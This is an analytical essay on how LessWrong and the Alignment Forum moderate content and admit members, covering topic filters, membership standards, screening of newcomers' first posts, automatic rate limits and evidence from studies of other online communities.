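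Some users defended the deletion, arguing that so much depends on AI going well that even a trillionth of a percentage point of extra risk outweighs the value of any blog post. An opponent replied that nobody could assign such a probability. The argument is also too broad, because a moderator could use it to justify deleting almost anything about AI.

The ban has since lapsed, and the present team deletes things more openly. It records deletions and bans in a public log, and authors keep access to whatever the moderators remove. The team still reserves the right to remove, "to a very limited degree", material that seriously threatens the site's long-term values. Asked what that meant, a moderator said that such cases would be extremely rare, and that the team would rather admit it might delete something than promise never to and regret it. The moderators decided that in most cases they could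 leave the post out of the site's listings, so that only people with a link would find it.

### When AI took over

LessWrong's topics drifted in 2022, as Yudkowsky had worried they would. According to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a moderator's post, none of the site's main subject tags covered more than 30% of posts in 2021. Posts about AI then rose sharply in April 2022, while the number on most other subjects stayed about the same. The frontpage was often almost entirely about AI.

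The later figures are cumulative, but they give a rough minimum for AI's share of posts. Lightcone Infrastructure's running totals by tag are 20,017 posts on AI, 8,043 on world modeling (how things work, from physics to history) and 5,966 on rationality. A post can have several of the seven main tags, but almost every post has at least one, so the site can't have many more posts than the sum of the seven totals, 46,716. AI therefore accounts for at least about 43% of the site's posts. If its share was below 30% in earlier years as well as in 2021, it must have been well above 43% since then.

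The moderator attributed the increase in AI posts to two alarming posts by Yudkowsky, the release of the AI models PaLM and DALL-E 2, and new programs that were training people for full-time work on AI safety. No change in the on-topic rule caused it. The moderator wasn't sure it was bad for so many people to be working on what might be the world's most important problem, but worried that people with other things to contribute might see a page full of AI and leave. The moderator also thought LessWrong's advantage in thinking about AI came from its culture of careful reasoning, and worried that newcomers might not absorb that culture if nobody was writing about it.

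The team responded by changing what the site displayed. It made a selection of Yudkowsky's founding essays short enough to read in a weekend, and filled the slots for older recommendations with posts on rationality and world modeling. In January 2023 it also made its subject filters more prominent, as *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* describes. For each subject, readers can hide the posts, halve the karma that the homepage counts for them, or add 25 points to it. For anyone who hadn't chosen their own settings, the site now added 10 points to posts on rationality and world modeling.

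The 10-karma bonus has a small effect on ranking. Suppose a post about AI has 40 karma and a post about rationality, published at the same time, has 32. The bonus raises the second to 42 and puts it ahead. If they have 200 and 150, the bonus doesn't change their order, so the most popular AI posts keep their places.

The readers who replied to the 2022 post wanted different things. One had been there from the beginning and came almost entirely for the AI posts. This reader asked for adjustable filters and was delighted to learn that the site already had them. Another read almost none of the AI posts and visited less because there were too many and they seldom cited earlier work, which made it hard to tell new ideas from reinvented ones. A third found talk of AI doom so distressing that hiding the subject wasn't enough, since untagged posts and passing references still got through. The team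 later began using a language model to tag new posts sooner, which should have helped with the untagged ones.

In 2023 one of the moderators listed subjects on which a newcomer's first post would get much closer scrutiny. AI was on the list simply because so many people were writing about it. The moderator suggested that newcomers do some basic reading first, and drafted a list of common failures, such as proposing an AI that is useless because it does nothing.

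The other subjects were quantum immortality (the idea that you will always find yourself in a branch of the universe where you survived), Roko's basilisk, and acausal extortion (threats between agents that cannot communicate and can only predict each other). The moderator accepted that someone could say something new about these, but thought that in practice they attracted people stuck in a loop of anxiety, who kept finding new details to worry about. The basilisk was therefore restricted again thirteen years after the deletion, this time with an explanation and without a ban.

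### Experts' attention and the work between fields

Some expert forums set much firmer limits on subjects. MathOverflow takes questions at the level of mathematical research, and its users send easier ones to a sister site. On r/AskHistorians, a history forum on Reddit, moderators don't allow questions about the last 20 years. That rule is much easier to apply than LessWrong's requirement that a post not depend on current events. The r/AskHistorians moderators also delete answers that lack depth, so a reader may find a popular question with no answers. Physics Forums allows discussion of climate science but not of climate politics. In *Changes to politics discussion policy*, one student supported keeping all politics off a site where students expected reliable answers.

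The scope rules may not be the reason for any good answers on these sites, since many of MathOverflow's users are professional mathematicians and the moderators of r/AskHistorians remove weak answers as well as unsuitable questions. But these examples suggest that it matters where excluded material goes. A student with an easy mathematics question loses little by asking it on a sister site that plenty of people read. LessWrong's personal blog is a worse substitute if many readers don't know how to see it.

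The case for scope rules is that experts have little time and will leave a forum that wastes it. LessWrong's experience in 2022 supports this, since at least one reader did cut back. But the posts that overwhelmed that reader were on topic, and a rule about subjects can't reduce an excess of posts on the permitted subject. The moderators ended up relying on filters and stricter standards for newcomers.

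The case against these rules is that some important work lies between fields. The frontpage tests seem likely to disadvantage AI governance more than, say, research into the inner workings of neural networks. A post about a bill before a legislature concerns current events, and its author usually wants to persuade someone. *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* argues that even purely technical solutions need input from law and policy before anyone can put them into practice, so a community that concentrates on technical work will miss part of the problem.

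Whether LessWrong neglects AI governance depends heavily on what one counts. A user complained of this neglect in April 2025, in *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*. A second user classified a sample of posts with the AI tag and found that 34% were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% were possibly relevant. The first user counted only 12–15% from the same titles. The sample seems to have been a few dozen posts, but a larger one wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because the second user counted anything relevant to policy and the first counted only posts mainly about it. The site's own tags give a lower figure, with 1,132 posts under AI governance, or about 6% of the AI total. Only 14 posts are tagged AI ethics, though authors may have used other tags for the same subjects.

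These figures cover only posts submitted to LessWrong. They can't show whether moderators moved governance posts to the personal blog more often than other posts, or how many policy experts never posted. Several users thought that many never did. One said that policy people would be reluctant to comment because LessWrong didn't suit their style and because hostile outsiders could use their presence against them. Another noticed that many of them wrote Substack newsletters without reposting them to LessWrong. A third blamed LessWrong's expectation that people say what is true even when it is tactless, because saying such things could ruin a political career. Someone else replied that complete honesty with politicians can be remarkably effective.

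None of these explanations involves the frontpage tests, so relaxing the tests might not bring in many policy experts. The tests also don't keep governance out entirely. *Best practices already exist*, an essay on AI governance, appeared on the Alignment Forum, which has a narrower scope than LessWrong. The essay blamed much of the technical researchers' reluctance on an "ugh-field around politics", a habit of flinching away from the subject, and reported that a growing number of these researchers were moving into advocacy and often doing very well.

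A user replying to the 2022 post saw a "mostly unresolved" disconnect between the alignment community and mainstream machine learning, another neighboring field, though the trend looked promising. The stricter standard for first posts on AI could make the disconnect worse. In the 2023 discussion, a user distinguished challenging the site's basic assumptions, which was welcome, from repeating an objection that people there had already answered at length, such as that one can simply unplug a dangerous computer. An experienced engineer who has never read LessWrong may do both in the same post, and a moderator with many submissions to review may notice only the repeated objection.

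One user in the governance discussion suggested a separate forum for AI policy. The user who had started the discussion worried that policy experts there might get the main problems wrong with nobody to correct them, and asked whether technical people would at least comment.

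## How the Alignment Forum decides who may post

A separate forum for AI policy would have to decide who could post. Technical researchers have faced this question twice, on the Agent Foundations Forum and on the Alignment Forum that replaced it.

### The Agent Foundations Forum

MIRI opened the Agent Foundations Forum in March 2015 for technical discussion of the problems on its research agenda and similar ones, according to its *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). *Welcome, new contributors!* explains that many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory. MIRI wanted them to work where others could read along and eventually join in. It had tried sending academics to LessWrong, but one of the organizers wrote in *New forum for MIRI research* (2015) that they wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as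 decision theory.

Only people the administrators had invited could post or comment. Anyone else could sign up through Facebook, which reduced spam, and submit a link to something published elsewhere. At first only members could see the link. After one member liked it, members could reply, and after a second like, everyone could see it. The administrators planned to invite people who had submitted a few links to good work of their own.

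The rules about subjects were also narrow. The moderators counted general advances in AI and machine learning as off topic, along with existential risk, effective altruism and human rationality. One annoyed reader called this an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and refused to take part, arguing that safety research would not arise separately from the rest of AI. A researcher who worked for MIRI replied that a post on whether deep learning could learn human values would be welcome, but one on how well it did at standard tasks would not. Much alignment research has since been about deep learning systems, which lends some support to the reader's argument.

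After LessWrong relaunched, many researchers started posting there instead of on the older forum, IAFF. In *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*, one user objected to this shift. They had hoped IAFF would eventually attract the whole field, and they could not find the alignment posts on LessWrong without searching through everything else. Someone who had only posted on LessWrong replied that they had assumed IAFF was for "pages of equations".

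In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018), the LessWrong team said it built the Alignment Forum to replace an older site that was hard to maintain, was hard for new researchers to get into, and served only one of several approaches to alignment. The new forum has a looser on-topic rule. A thought belongs there if you would mention it to a colleague in your lab or at a research workshop.

### How an outsider's comment gets in

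The Alignment Forum kept membership by invitation, but its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply to the researchers.

If the graduate student from earlier disagrees with an Alignment Forum post, they can comment on the LessWrong copy. Once LessWrong's moderators have approved the student's first contribution, later comments appear immediately, and anyone can reply to or vote on them. A comment reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member promotes it, either deliberately or by replying to it from the Alignment Forum, which makes the software bring it over automatically. One moderator had the impression that most outsiders' comments arrived through such replies.

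The student can now vote on Alignment Forum material and starts earning Alignment Forum karma. The forum keeps this score separate so that it reflects what technical researchers think, and shows no other score. According to Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, if members often promote the student's work and give it a lot of karma, the software recommends the student to the moderators as a possible member. The moderators then decide whether to admit the student.

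Promoting posts has sometimes been more restricted than promoting comments. According to the forum's own descriptions, any member can promote either. But a moderator once told an author that only eight people could promote an outsider's post, and that other members could suggest posts for promotion. The eight included LessWrong staff and several researchers, among them Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI.

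One LessWrong user objected to having a visible upper layer, replying to the beta announcement, "Please at least hide our lack of worth from us". The same user rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialized forums. Another user just wanted a button to hide the alignment posts.

### A quiet place and a way in

The founders wanted established researchers to talk to one another without distraction and new researchers to be able to join the field. Almost all the researchers they asked about the plan said they would not take part in an open forum, because the discussion on open forums was so poor. A moderator later said that restricting who could post was almost the whole value of the site to these researchers. But Habryka called helping newcomers a core goal, and the team launched the forum with three introductory series of posts.

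These aims conflict when an outsider's comment is promising but not very good. Promoting it would encourage the outsider and might start a useful conversation, but researchers came to the forum to avoid reading comments like that. As a compromise, the founders let newcomers practice on LessWrong, where willing researchers could find them. This works well if enough researchers look there, but otherwise newcomers are mostly read by other newcomers.

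A survey of 34 people invited to the beta somewhat reassured the team about the connection with LessWrong. On a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant the connection would not affect how much they contributed, the average answer was 3.7 and only one person answered below 3. But the team had chosen whom to invite, and many of the researchers it most wanted already read LessWrong, so the survey was unlikely to include people whom LessWrong put off.

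The team also had a practical reason for the connection, since earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular participants and it is hard to get people to check several websites. The Alignment Forum did attract enough participants. By August 2021, according to *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments since 2018, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. The people surveyed before the launch had expected to produce a combined total of about one post and three comments a day.

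The forum had only 50 to 100 members at the time, so most of the contributors must have been people who could not post there freely. This is good evidence that outsiders could get in, but the number of suitable contributions left out is unknown because nobody published a count of what members did not select.

### How people became members

The forum started with 50 to 100 members, and the team said at the start that the number would grow slowly. The team planned to let a moderator from each of MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley invite people, since researchers there knew the field better than the people who built the website. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the moderators would probably offer membership only after several existing members were excited to see a person's work.

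A moderator who was about to take over admissions said a simple test was to read someone's comments on Alignment Forum posts and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?" If the answer was yes, it made little sense to keep approving the person's comments one at a time. The moderator admitted that it was harder to say what made a comment worth promoting.

The same moderator explained more when a new member asked, on behalf of others, why their own application had been approved. Before a writing day at MIRI's summer program for researchers, the moderator had gone through a backlog of applications and approved three or four. People could get in by writing comments that members promoted, by having done good alignment work that led the moderator to recognize their name, or by attending an event whose organizers thought the participants should be members.

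Admitting people whose names the moderator recognizes is quick and probably leads to few bad mistakes, since a researcher whose work the moderator already admires is unlikely to lower the standard. But it depends on what the moderator happens to have read, and invitations to events also tend to go to people with connections. A stranger had to rely on getting comments promoted, which barely worked for a while. The moderator said that before they took over, nobody had been paying active attention to promoting posts or comments or to adding members.

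Promotion was inconsistent even when someone was responsible for it. The puzzled author mentioned above had seen one post go to the Alignment Forum while others that seemed more relevant stayed on LessWrong, and asked whether every moderator had read those and rejected them. Two people with the power to promote posts replied that the moderators had more likely overlooked them. One said they promoted posts "pretty haphazard[ly]" and couldn't remember ever promoting one they hadn't known about before it appeared. Authors could therefore learn very little about a post's quality from the fact that it stayed on LessWrong.

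### The 2021 complaint

The longest public argument about membership began with a doctoral student in machine learning who studied how AI models work internally (interpretability). The student described what happened in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021).

The student had applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing. In December a co-author, Owen Shen, who was already a member, contacted a moderator he knew. The moderator suggested that they publish their review of interpretability research on LessWrong and wait for promotion, but they preferred to post it from Shen's account. A third application also went unanswered. The student learned only in April 2021, when Shen asked again, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong. The review appeared on the Alignment Forum with the student's name on it, but the student could not reply to comments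 there. Shen then asked whether the review had changed the moderators' minds. It hadn't, and it turned out that nobody was in charge of admitting members.

The student complained that applicants could not find out what the standards were unless they knew somebody, but did not object to the standards being high. The student thought this kept out useful contributors and would make alignment look even more like a fringe interest to other AI researchers. The student also found it strange that people joined a technical forum by way of a site about rationality, whose reputation an academic might not want to share. In a later comment, the student warned against giving the impression of "an old boys' club".

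The moderator who replied apologized and agreed that the application form was misleading. The team did not answer applications individually but kept them for when it decided to invite people. The moderator mainly argued that the student had misunderstood what membership was for. Members can put other people's work on the forum, so a member is more like a curator than an author, and most people with posts there are not members. Replying to work on the forum was also much easier than replying to a journal article, because anyone could comment on LessWrong and a relevant, high-quality comment would usually reach the Alignment Forum within a day.

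This is a good answer to the charge that the forum shut people out, but a weaker defense of the high bar. Another member, who had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, was surprised to hear that curation was part of the job. The moderator then confirmed that a few users did almost all of the promoting. If most members hardly curate, membership mainly gives them the right to post and comment without review. The forum could have offered that right separately to people it trusted as authors but not as curators, and the student was asking for little more than that.

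The moderator also said that the team had considered the student's application and rejected it, and would do so again without more relevant papers or very good references. But the moderator admitted to a possible blind spot about interpretability. Researchers in that area could publish in ordinary computer science journals and conferences, so the moderators had missed much of their work. The moderator thought the policy might well change and that the refusal might come to look silly. Interpretability has since become one of the main branches of alignment research. A published standard might not have changed the decision, but it would have made it easier for applicants to point out such a blind spot.

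Several people in the discussion meant different things when they argued about whether the forum was "closed". One member suggested separating who can read from who can write. Alignment research had become much easier to read than most academic work. The member came to believe that it was also easier to contribute to only after reading the explanation, and doubted that academics would agree, because they would arrive from a link, try to comment and fail.

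The website made this worse by showing visitors who had not logged in a comment box with a submit button. If they wrote something and then logged in with a non-member's account, the box and their text disappeared. The moderators had not known about this bug. They preferred people to contact them through a chat button in the corner of the screen, but the student had never realized it was a chat button, and Shen had switched it off years earlier. At the time, the moderator received one or two requests a month about promotion and could have handled ten times as many.

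One of the system's designers concluded that it was clearly not working. The designers couldn't say in advance who would be a good member, so they had kept the standard high and vague, and tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. That designer still worried about opening the forum completely. If quality fell gradually, someone would have to take access away from members, which is much harder than never granting it.

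The team had rejected trial memberships for a similar reason. Nearly everyone it consulted expected people to be angry when a trial ended without an offer. The moderator remembered feeling frustrated after internships that hadn't led to jobs, even when it had been clear from the start that they probably wouldn't.

### The review queue

At first the moderator also opposed letting outsiders submit work directly, because authors would spend dozens of hours on a post before learning that nobody would publish it, and explaining every rejection would take two or three full-time staff. The student replied that a one-sentence explanation was better than none, and that people would not be angry about it if the forum had promised them only one sentence.

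The moderator then proposed a compromise in the same discussion, and the forum had adopted it by August 2021. A non-member can submit a post or comment to the Alignment Forum. It appears on LessWrong immediately, and an administrator decides within three days whether to accept it for the Alignment Forum, based partly on how people on LessWrong have responded. A rejected author gets an explanation of at least one sentence. The forum's notice to non-members who submit something describes the same procedure.

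The cause of this change is unusually clear because the complaint, the proposal and the new rule followed one another within months, and the rule closely matches the proposal. The effect on contributors is much harder to judge because the team has not published how many submissions it receives, what proportion it accepts or how often it meets the three-day limit.

On paper, the new procedure fixed the part of the complaint that concerned silence. An outsider no longer has to hope that a member will notice a comment. Unlike on the Agent Foundations Forum, the outsider can also write on the site itself and get replies before anyone has approved the work. Becoming a member still depended as much on trust as before. An independent board that includes representatives of the main alignment organizations oversees major decisions, but *Welcome & FAQ!* describes no way for a rejected applicant to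 appeal to it.

One newcomer's later experience suggests that messages to the moderators could still go unanswered. In *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, the newcomer describes using the chat button, talking privately with a moderator who eventually stopped answering, emailing the team without success and finally commenting in an open thread. This is only the newcomer's account, and the moderators may have had good reasons to end the conversation.

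### The forum since then

The team had trouble finding time for the Alignment Forum in the following years. In late 2021, a reader new to the field took the recommended reading list literally, started with the illustrated version of a series on agents at the top, and found it a confusing introduction. When another reader pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, a moderator agreed that it needed updating and said they had been meaning to do it for a while. Updating the list didn't require lowering the forum's standards, so at least some of the difficulty for newcomers came from neglect.

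By 2023 the moderators had doubts about tying the Alignment Forum to LessWrong. A user thought it odd that someone might need to have read LessWrong's founding essays to post about interpretability on the Alignment Forum. A moderator answered that basically everyone in the field had read them when the forum opened. Now that the field was much bigger, the moderator rather wished that alignment researchers had another forum, so that LessWrong would be freer to shape its own culture. The team might rename the Alignment Forum, start a broader one, or close it and let others fill the gap. Two years earlier, a moderator had worried that the Alignment Forum would lose too many participants as a separate site, but had said that the biggest obstacle to separation was the team's limited capacity.

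The Alignment Forum stayed open. Lightcone still listed it among its projects in the December 2025 appeal, and members' pages there still serve as professional profiles. For example, the organizers of a planned alignment journal link to an adviser's Alignment Forum profile alongside his Google Scholar page.

Newcomers now also hear about the Alignment Forum from chatbots. Raemon reported in *Raemon's Shortform* spending 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post the kind of work that new users were sending to LessWrong. All of them suggested LessWrong, and ChatGPT also suggested the Alignment Forum. If a newcomer submits an essay there, it goes to LessWrong while an administrator decides whether it belongs on the Alignment Forum.

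## How newcomers are screened

By spring 2023, LessWrong was getting twice as much traffic as a year earlier, according to its Google Analytics figures. The team was debating whether activity would double again or grow fivefold by the end of the year. In a later fundraising appeal, *the lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone attributed the spike largely to the launch of ChatGPT and to two pieces by Yudkowsky on the danger of AI, one of them in *Time* magazine.

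In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), the moderators wrote that the new arrivals seemed to care about AI but not especially about the site's standards for arguing about it. They also thought submissions had got worse. The evidence was thin, mostly a moderator noticing that they were downvoting many more posts than before. But a decline was plausible, because people who found LessWrong when it was obscure had usually come from related blogs or from AI research and were likely to fit in, whereas newcomers could now find it through a newspaper.

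The moderators used to let through almost anything earnest or reasonably well written, and downvoted what they thought was bad. One of them put this standard at level 2 on a rough scale, with spam at 0 and the work of the best researchers at 7. This moderator wanted to raise it to between 2.5 and 4, where level 4 would exclude questions that the standard introductions already answer. The team started by holding new users' comments until a moderator approved them. It also required users to have somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before they could vote.

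### First posts and comments

In LessWrong's guide for new users, the site's lead moderator says a first submission is more likely to succeed if it shows some grasp of the basics, such as thinking in probabilities and not arguing over definitions. It should also make its point clear at the start, address existing arguments on the subject, and be written for LessWrong's readers instead of pasted in from another blog. First posts about AI face a higher standard. After approving someone's first submission, the moderators usually watch the next few before they stop checking. The software sends users back for review if their karma turns negative or if readers downvote several of their submissions in a row.

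The moderators discourage fiction as a first post because they can't judge a story from its opening paragraphs and don't have time to read the rest. They also discourage long manifestos because most people's first manifesto isn't very good. They look much more closely at first posts from people who want help with depression or a mysterious illness. One moderator felt bad about this, but said that so many people had once come for help that it had warped the community. The moderator compared a first post to a university application, since universities provide mental health care to their students but don't admit people because they need it.

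New authors saw the same comparison in a notice on the page where they wrote their first post. One reader said it would make them put off posting for too long and perhaps discard several decent ideas while waiting for one they were sure of. Another wondered whether that meant the notice was working as intended. The moderator responsible for it was worried, because the people who read such notices most carefully may also be the most likely to write something good. After a week, submissions hadn't obviously fallen, but that is only slightly reassuring, since a few careful people could have stayed away without visibly changing the total.

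For a couple of weeks that spring, the moderators rejected about nine comments a day from newer users, nearly 80% of the total, and saw two or three that met the standard. They also rejected a few posts a day, and moderation took a couple of person-hours daily. By June the spike had passed, and they were reviewing about 20 posts and comments a day from newer users. Submissions have grown a great deal since then. When the team tightened its limits on machine-written text in March 2026, it did not change the quality standard for new users, according to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*.

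The EA Forum's moderators also check each user's first post or comment, but they say this is to prevent spam. In *new start here*, one of them advises newcomers to begin with a comment, because the moderators often have to move first posts to the personal blog for breaking a forum norm. A weak first post there is therefore more likely to lose most of its readers than to be removed.

### Automatic rate limits

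Checking first submissions doesn't stop people from writing many mediocre comments once they get in. For years LessWrong's moderators kept a growing list of such users. Banning them felt too harsh, so the moderators would eventually give up and approve them. Rate limits were a milder option. Moderators imposed them by hand at first, and in June 2023 the software began to impose them automatically. Raemon, the moderator who designed the system, explained the change in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023).

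The software looks at a user's total karma, at the karma of their last 20 posts and comments ("recent karma"), and at how many different people have downvoted those contributions. It ignores users' votes for themselves. These were the published limits on comments as of January 2025:

| User's karma | Different downvoters needed | Limit on comments |
|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | none | 3 a day |
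| Total of −1 or less | none | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of 1 or less, total below 2,000 | none | 3 a day |
| Recent karma of −1 or less | 3 | 1 an hour |
| Recent karma of −5 or less | 4 | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of −15 or less, total of 500 or less | 4 | 1 every 3 days |
| −30 or less on the past month's contributions, total of −1 or less | 5 | 1 a week |

Posts have similar limits. A user with less than 5 karma can publish two a week, and a user with negative karma can publish one every two weeks. The strictest limit is one post every four weeks.

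A new member has no karma, so a single downvote can be enough to limit them to one comment a day. Raemon expected this to be unfair to some people posting in good faith, and apologized in advance. He likened it to a spam filter that sometimes catches a legitimate message but lets you try again the next day.

For more established users, the thresholds can be rather arbitrary. One commenter imagined a user with 18 ordinary comments, which earn 2 points each for a total of 36, and two unpopular ones in a busy thread. If the unpopular comments get −19 each, the user's recent karma is −2 and they can comment once an hour. If those comments get −21 each, the user's recent karma is −6 and they can comment once a day. Another user complained that the software had told them to slow down although their last 20 comments went back months.

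Rate limits also make a downvote more powerful. In *rate limiting as a mod tool*, a user pointed out that someone could look for people with low recent scores and strong-downvote them until they could hardly use the site. Raemon's requirement of several different downvoters was meant to prevent this, but he later admitted that it didn't work very well. People who comment a lot pick up a few downvoters even if most readers like what they write, so they may already meet the requirement when one opponent's strong vote pushes them below the threshold.

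A user who had been limited this way offered some sarcastic *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*. The first was to strong-downvote bad comments on your post instead of replying to them. The second was that users who hit a limit could use their remaining comments to write things nobody would vote on, so that the unpopular ones dropped out of their last 20. Raemon had noticed the second trick and said that anyone who tried it would probably get a harsher limit. He also looked through this user's comments and thought the system probably shouldn't have limited the user. The limit had ended by then, and the user wondered if this made it "a self-correcting system".

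The moderators later decided to apply the escalating limits only to users with negative total karma, because they had no measure of downvoting accurate enough to avoid limiting the wrong people. The published list doesn't entirely match this decision, since it still has thresholds for users with hundreds of karma points. About a year after the list was last updated, a user with no obvious history of trouble was limited to three comments a day because their last 20 contributions had earned less than 2 points in total.

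Raemon accepted that people sometimes get downvoted for disagreeing with the site's consensus, though he didn't think this was usually the reason. In his experience, well-argued dissent usually gets a lot of upvotes, and users who complain of bias have usually argued badly or repeated something others have already answered. But he thought poor comments usually get mild upvotes if they agree with the consensus and mild downvotes if they don't. If that is right, the limits will eventually slow down a mediocre commenter who disagrees with the consensus but not an equally mediocre one who agrees with it.

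In April 2024, Habryka thought the limits' overall effect had been fairly minor and was hard to separate from everything else going on. He was more confident that they caused less conflict than temporary bans and were easier to reverse. Another moderator said the most useful measure would be whether people who write good things enjoyed the site more, and that it would probably be good to check. The EA Forum has since adopted LessWrong's automatic limits, partly because more new users were posting low-quality AI-generated material.

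### What a screen loses

LessWrong's moderators think of screening as a trade-off between accepting poor posts and rejecting good ones. Suppose 100 newcomers each submit a first post, and 10 of the posts are good. The moderators reject 90% of the poor posts and 20% of the good ones. Nine poor posts and eight good ones appear on the site, so the proportion of good posts rises from 10% to 47%, but the site loses two good posts.

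The screen blocks 81 poor posts and two good ones, so it is worthwhile if a good post does less than about 40 times as much good as a poor one does harm. That is probably true of most good first posts, but it might not be true of one whose author would have gone on to do important research. Moderators can't identify such a post in advance.

The answer also depends on volume, as one moderator argued in April 2023. Suppose the number of poor posts rises from 90 to 290 while the number of good ones stays at 10. The same screen lets through 29 poor posts and eight good ones, so only 22% of what appears is good. To get back to 47%, the moderators would have to reject about 97% of the poor posts. Unless their judgment also improves, they will reject more good ones too. A newcomer can therefore have a worse chance than someone who wrote an equally good post a year earlier, because more people are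 submitting poor ones.

A forum will rarely find out which good posts its moderators rejected. In the original example, the moderators reject 83 posts, two of which are good. Someone checking their work would have to read about 40 rejected posts to find one mistake, and then recognize that the post was good when a moderator hadn't. LessWrong's rejection rate for comments in April 2023 was close to the one in the example, but we can't tell from the rate how many of the rejected comments were good or how well the moderators judged them.

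LessWrong at least lets readers check its moderators' decisions. In *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), its lead moderator announced a public list of everything the team had rejected, without usernames but usually with a reason. Moderators choose from a set of standard reasons, such as beginner-level writing about AI, failure to address earlier discussion, an unclear introduction, muddled reasoning or gratuitous offensiveness, and often add a note. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can write to the team, bring it up in the monthly open thread or publish a post about it.

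The list was a compromise. Approving weak posts and leaving them to the voters would waste many people's time, but blocking them privately would prevent anyone from seeing whether the moderators were rejecting posts just because they disagreed with them. The lead moderator also hoped that newcomers would find the new system less frightening, since they would get a short private explanation where they might otherwise have got many downvotes. At least one newcomer, whose first posts had been published and done badly, wrote that they would have preferred a clear rejection and some friendly advice.

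A reader who looked through the list of rejected posts found one in Chinese, an account of hearing voices at night and a video containing a message for Yudkowsky. The reader said the list made their eyes hurt but increased their respect for the moderators. This is some evidence that many rejections were easy decisions. It also suggests why few people would read 40 of these posts to find one good one.

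Moderators are more likely to discover a mistake when the person affected complains. In April 2023, after an author wrote publicly about being rate-limited, a moderator read their work more closely, found the comments mostly fine and lifted the limit. But that author already had an account, some readers and the confidence to object. Most people whose first post fails screening have none of these and can easily go somewhere else. People who read the notice and never submit anything do not appear on the list.

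A forum could estimate roughly how many good posts it turns away by publishing a random tenth of the posts it was about to reject, without telling voters which ones they were, and counting how many of them readers liked. Readers would have to put up with more of the bad posts that screening is meant to keep out, but only for a few weeks.

### What other sites have found

Wikipedia went through something similar on a much larger scale. The number of active editors on its English edition peaked in 2007 and then fell for years. To find the cause, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, had people rate the first edits of a sample of newcomers from different years. The proportion of newcomers who were trying to help had not fallen much, but experienced editors were rejecting more of these newcomers' work. The editors now had software that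 let them undo edits very quickly, which Wikipedians had built to cope with a flood of vandalism during the site's rapid growth. Newcomers whose first edits were undone were less likely to stay.

The study was observational, so some of those newcomers may have been less committed to begin with. In *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated the parts of it that they could on 740 wikis hosted by Wikia. They found similar patterns, including that newcomers whose work had been rejected were less likely to keep contributing, so the result is probably not peculiar to Wikipedia.

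LessWrong's moderators believed that their newcomers had got worse, which would make strict screening easier to justify. They may have been right, but Halfaker and colleagues show how such an impression can be tested. Experienced users could rate a mix of first posts from 2021 and 2023 with the dates removed. The comparison with Wikipedia is imperfect, because fixing a sentence takes a minute and writing an essay may take a week. A rejected essayist has lost more time and might be angrier, but might also care enough to try again.

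Screening can also deter people who would have been accepted. Hill and Shaw (2021), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that suddenly began to require contributors to log in. The requirement deterred many bad edits, but most of the contributions lost were of higher quality. Logging in is a much smaller obstacle than LessWrong's review, though people who want to write long essays about AI may be harder to discourage than people who want to make a small correction.

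Reviewing posts before publication has had more encouraging results. Facebook lets group administrators require approval for each post, and Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied the effects in 233,402 groups in *Post Approvals in Online Communities*. Groups tended to turn the setting on after a surge in activity and in reported posts, much as LessWrong did. Afterwards, the groups had fewer posts, but members commented on those posts more, spent more time on them and reported them less. Administrators did not spend significantly more time in their groups on average, although they tended to appoint more helpers.

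This supports the moderators' claim that readers benefit from screening. It is less informative about what the groups lost, because nobody can comment on a post that never appeared. The groups also chose when to turn the setting on. If they did so during an unusually bad month, some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

The best experimental evidence is about telling newcomers the rules. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (Matias, 2019) reports an experiment run with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum with about 13 million subscribers. Software posted a comment with the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. In those discussions, newcomers were more than 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and 70% more newcomers took part on average.

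Because the test was randomized, it is strong evidence that stating strict rules doesn't have to scare people away. But r/science's rules were partly about harassment, so a newcomer could take them as a promise of protection, whereas LessWrong's notice told newcomers that they were applying for admission. LessWrong could easily run the same experiment by showing different notices to different new users and comparing how many submit something, get approved and are still writing six months later.

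### What newcomers are owed

Much of the anger about screening is about how moderators explain their decisions. One user had collected nearly 1,000 karma over almost 900 comments when the moderators limited them to one comment a day. A moderator told them that the limit was itself the warning, and that a little over one point per comment was a bad sign because it meant most of their comments were getting little positive response. The user called this astonishingly vague and said they had never seen a message board expect its members to be worth the trouble. They said they would have followed a clear rule if there had been one.

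Habryka responded to such complaints in April 2024 by explaining how he moderated. He thought he owed established users an explanation and a chance to change his mind, but owed new ones relatively little, since they hadn't yet invested much in the site. He judged people by their effect on the conversation, not by how hard they tried. He also avoided precise rules, since in his experience some people will always go up to the edge of them. He preferred something more like case law, where earlier decisions guide later ones. He conceded that many of his decisions would look arbitrary from outside.

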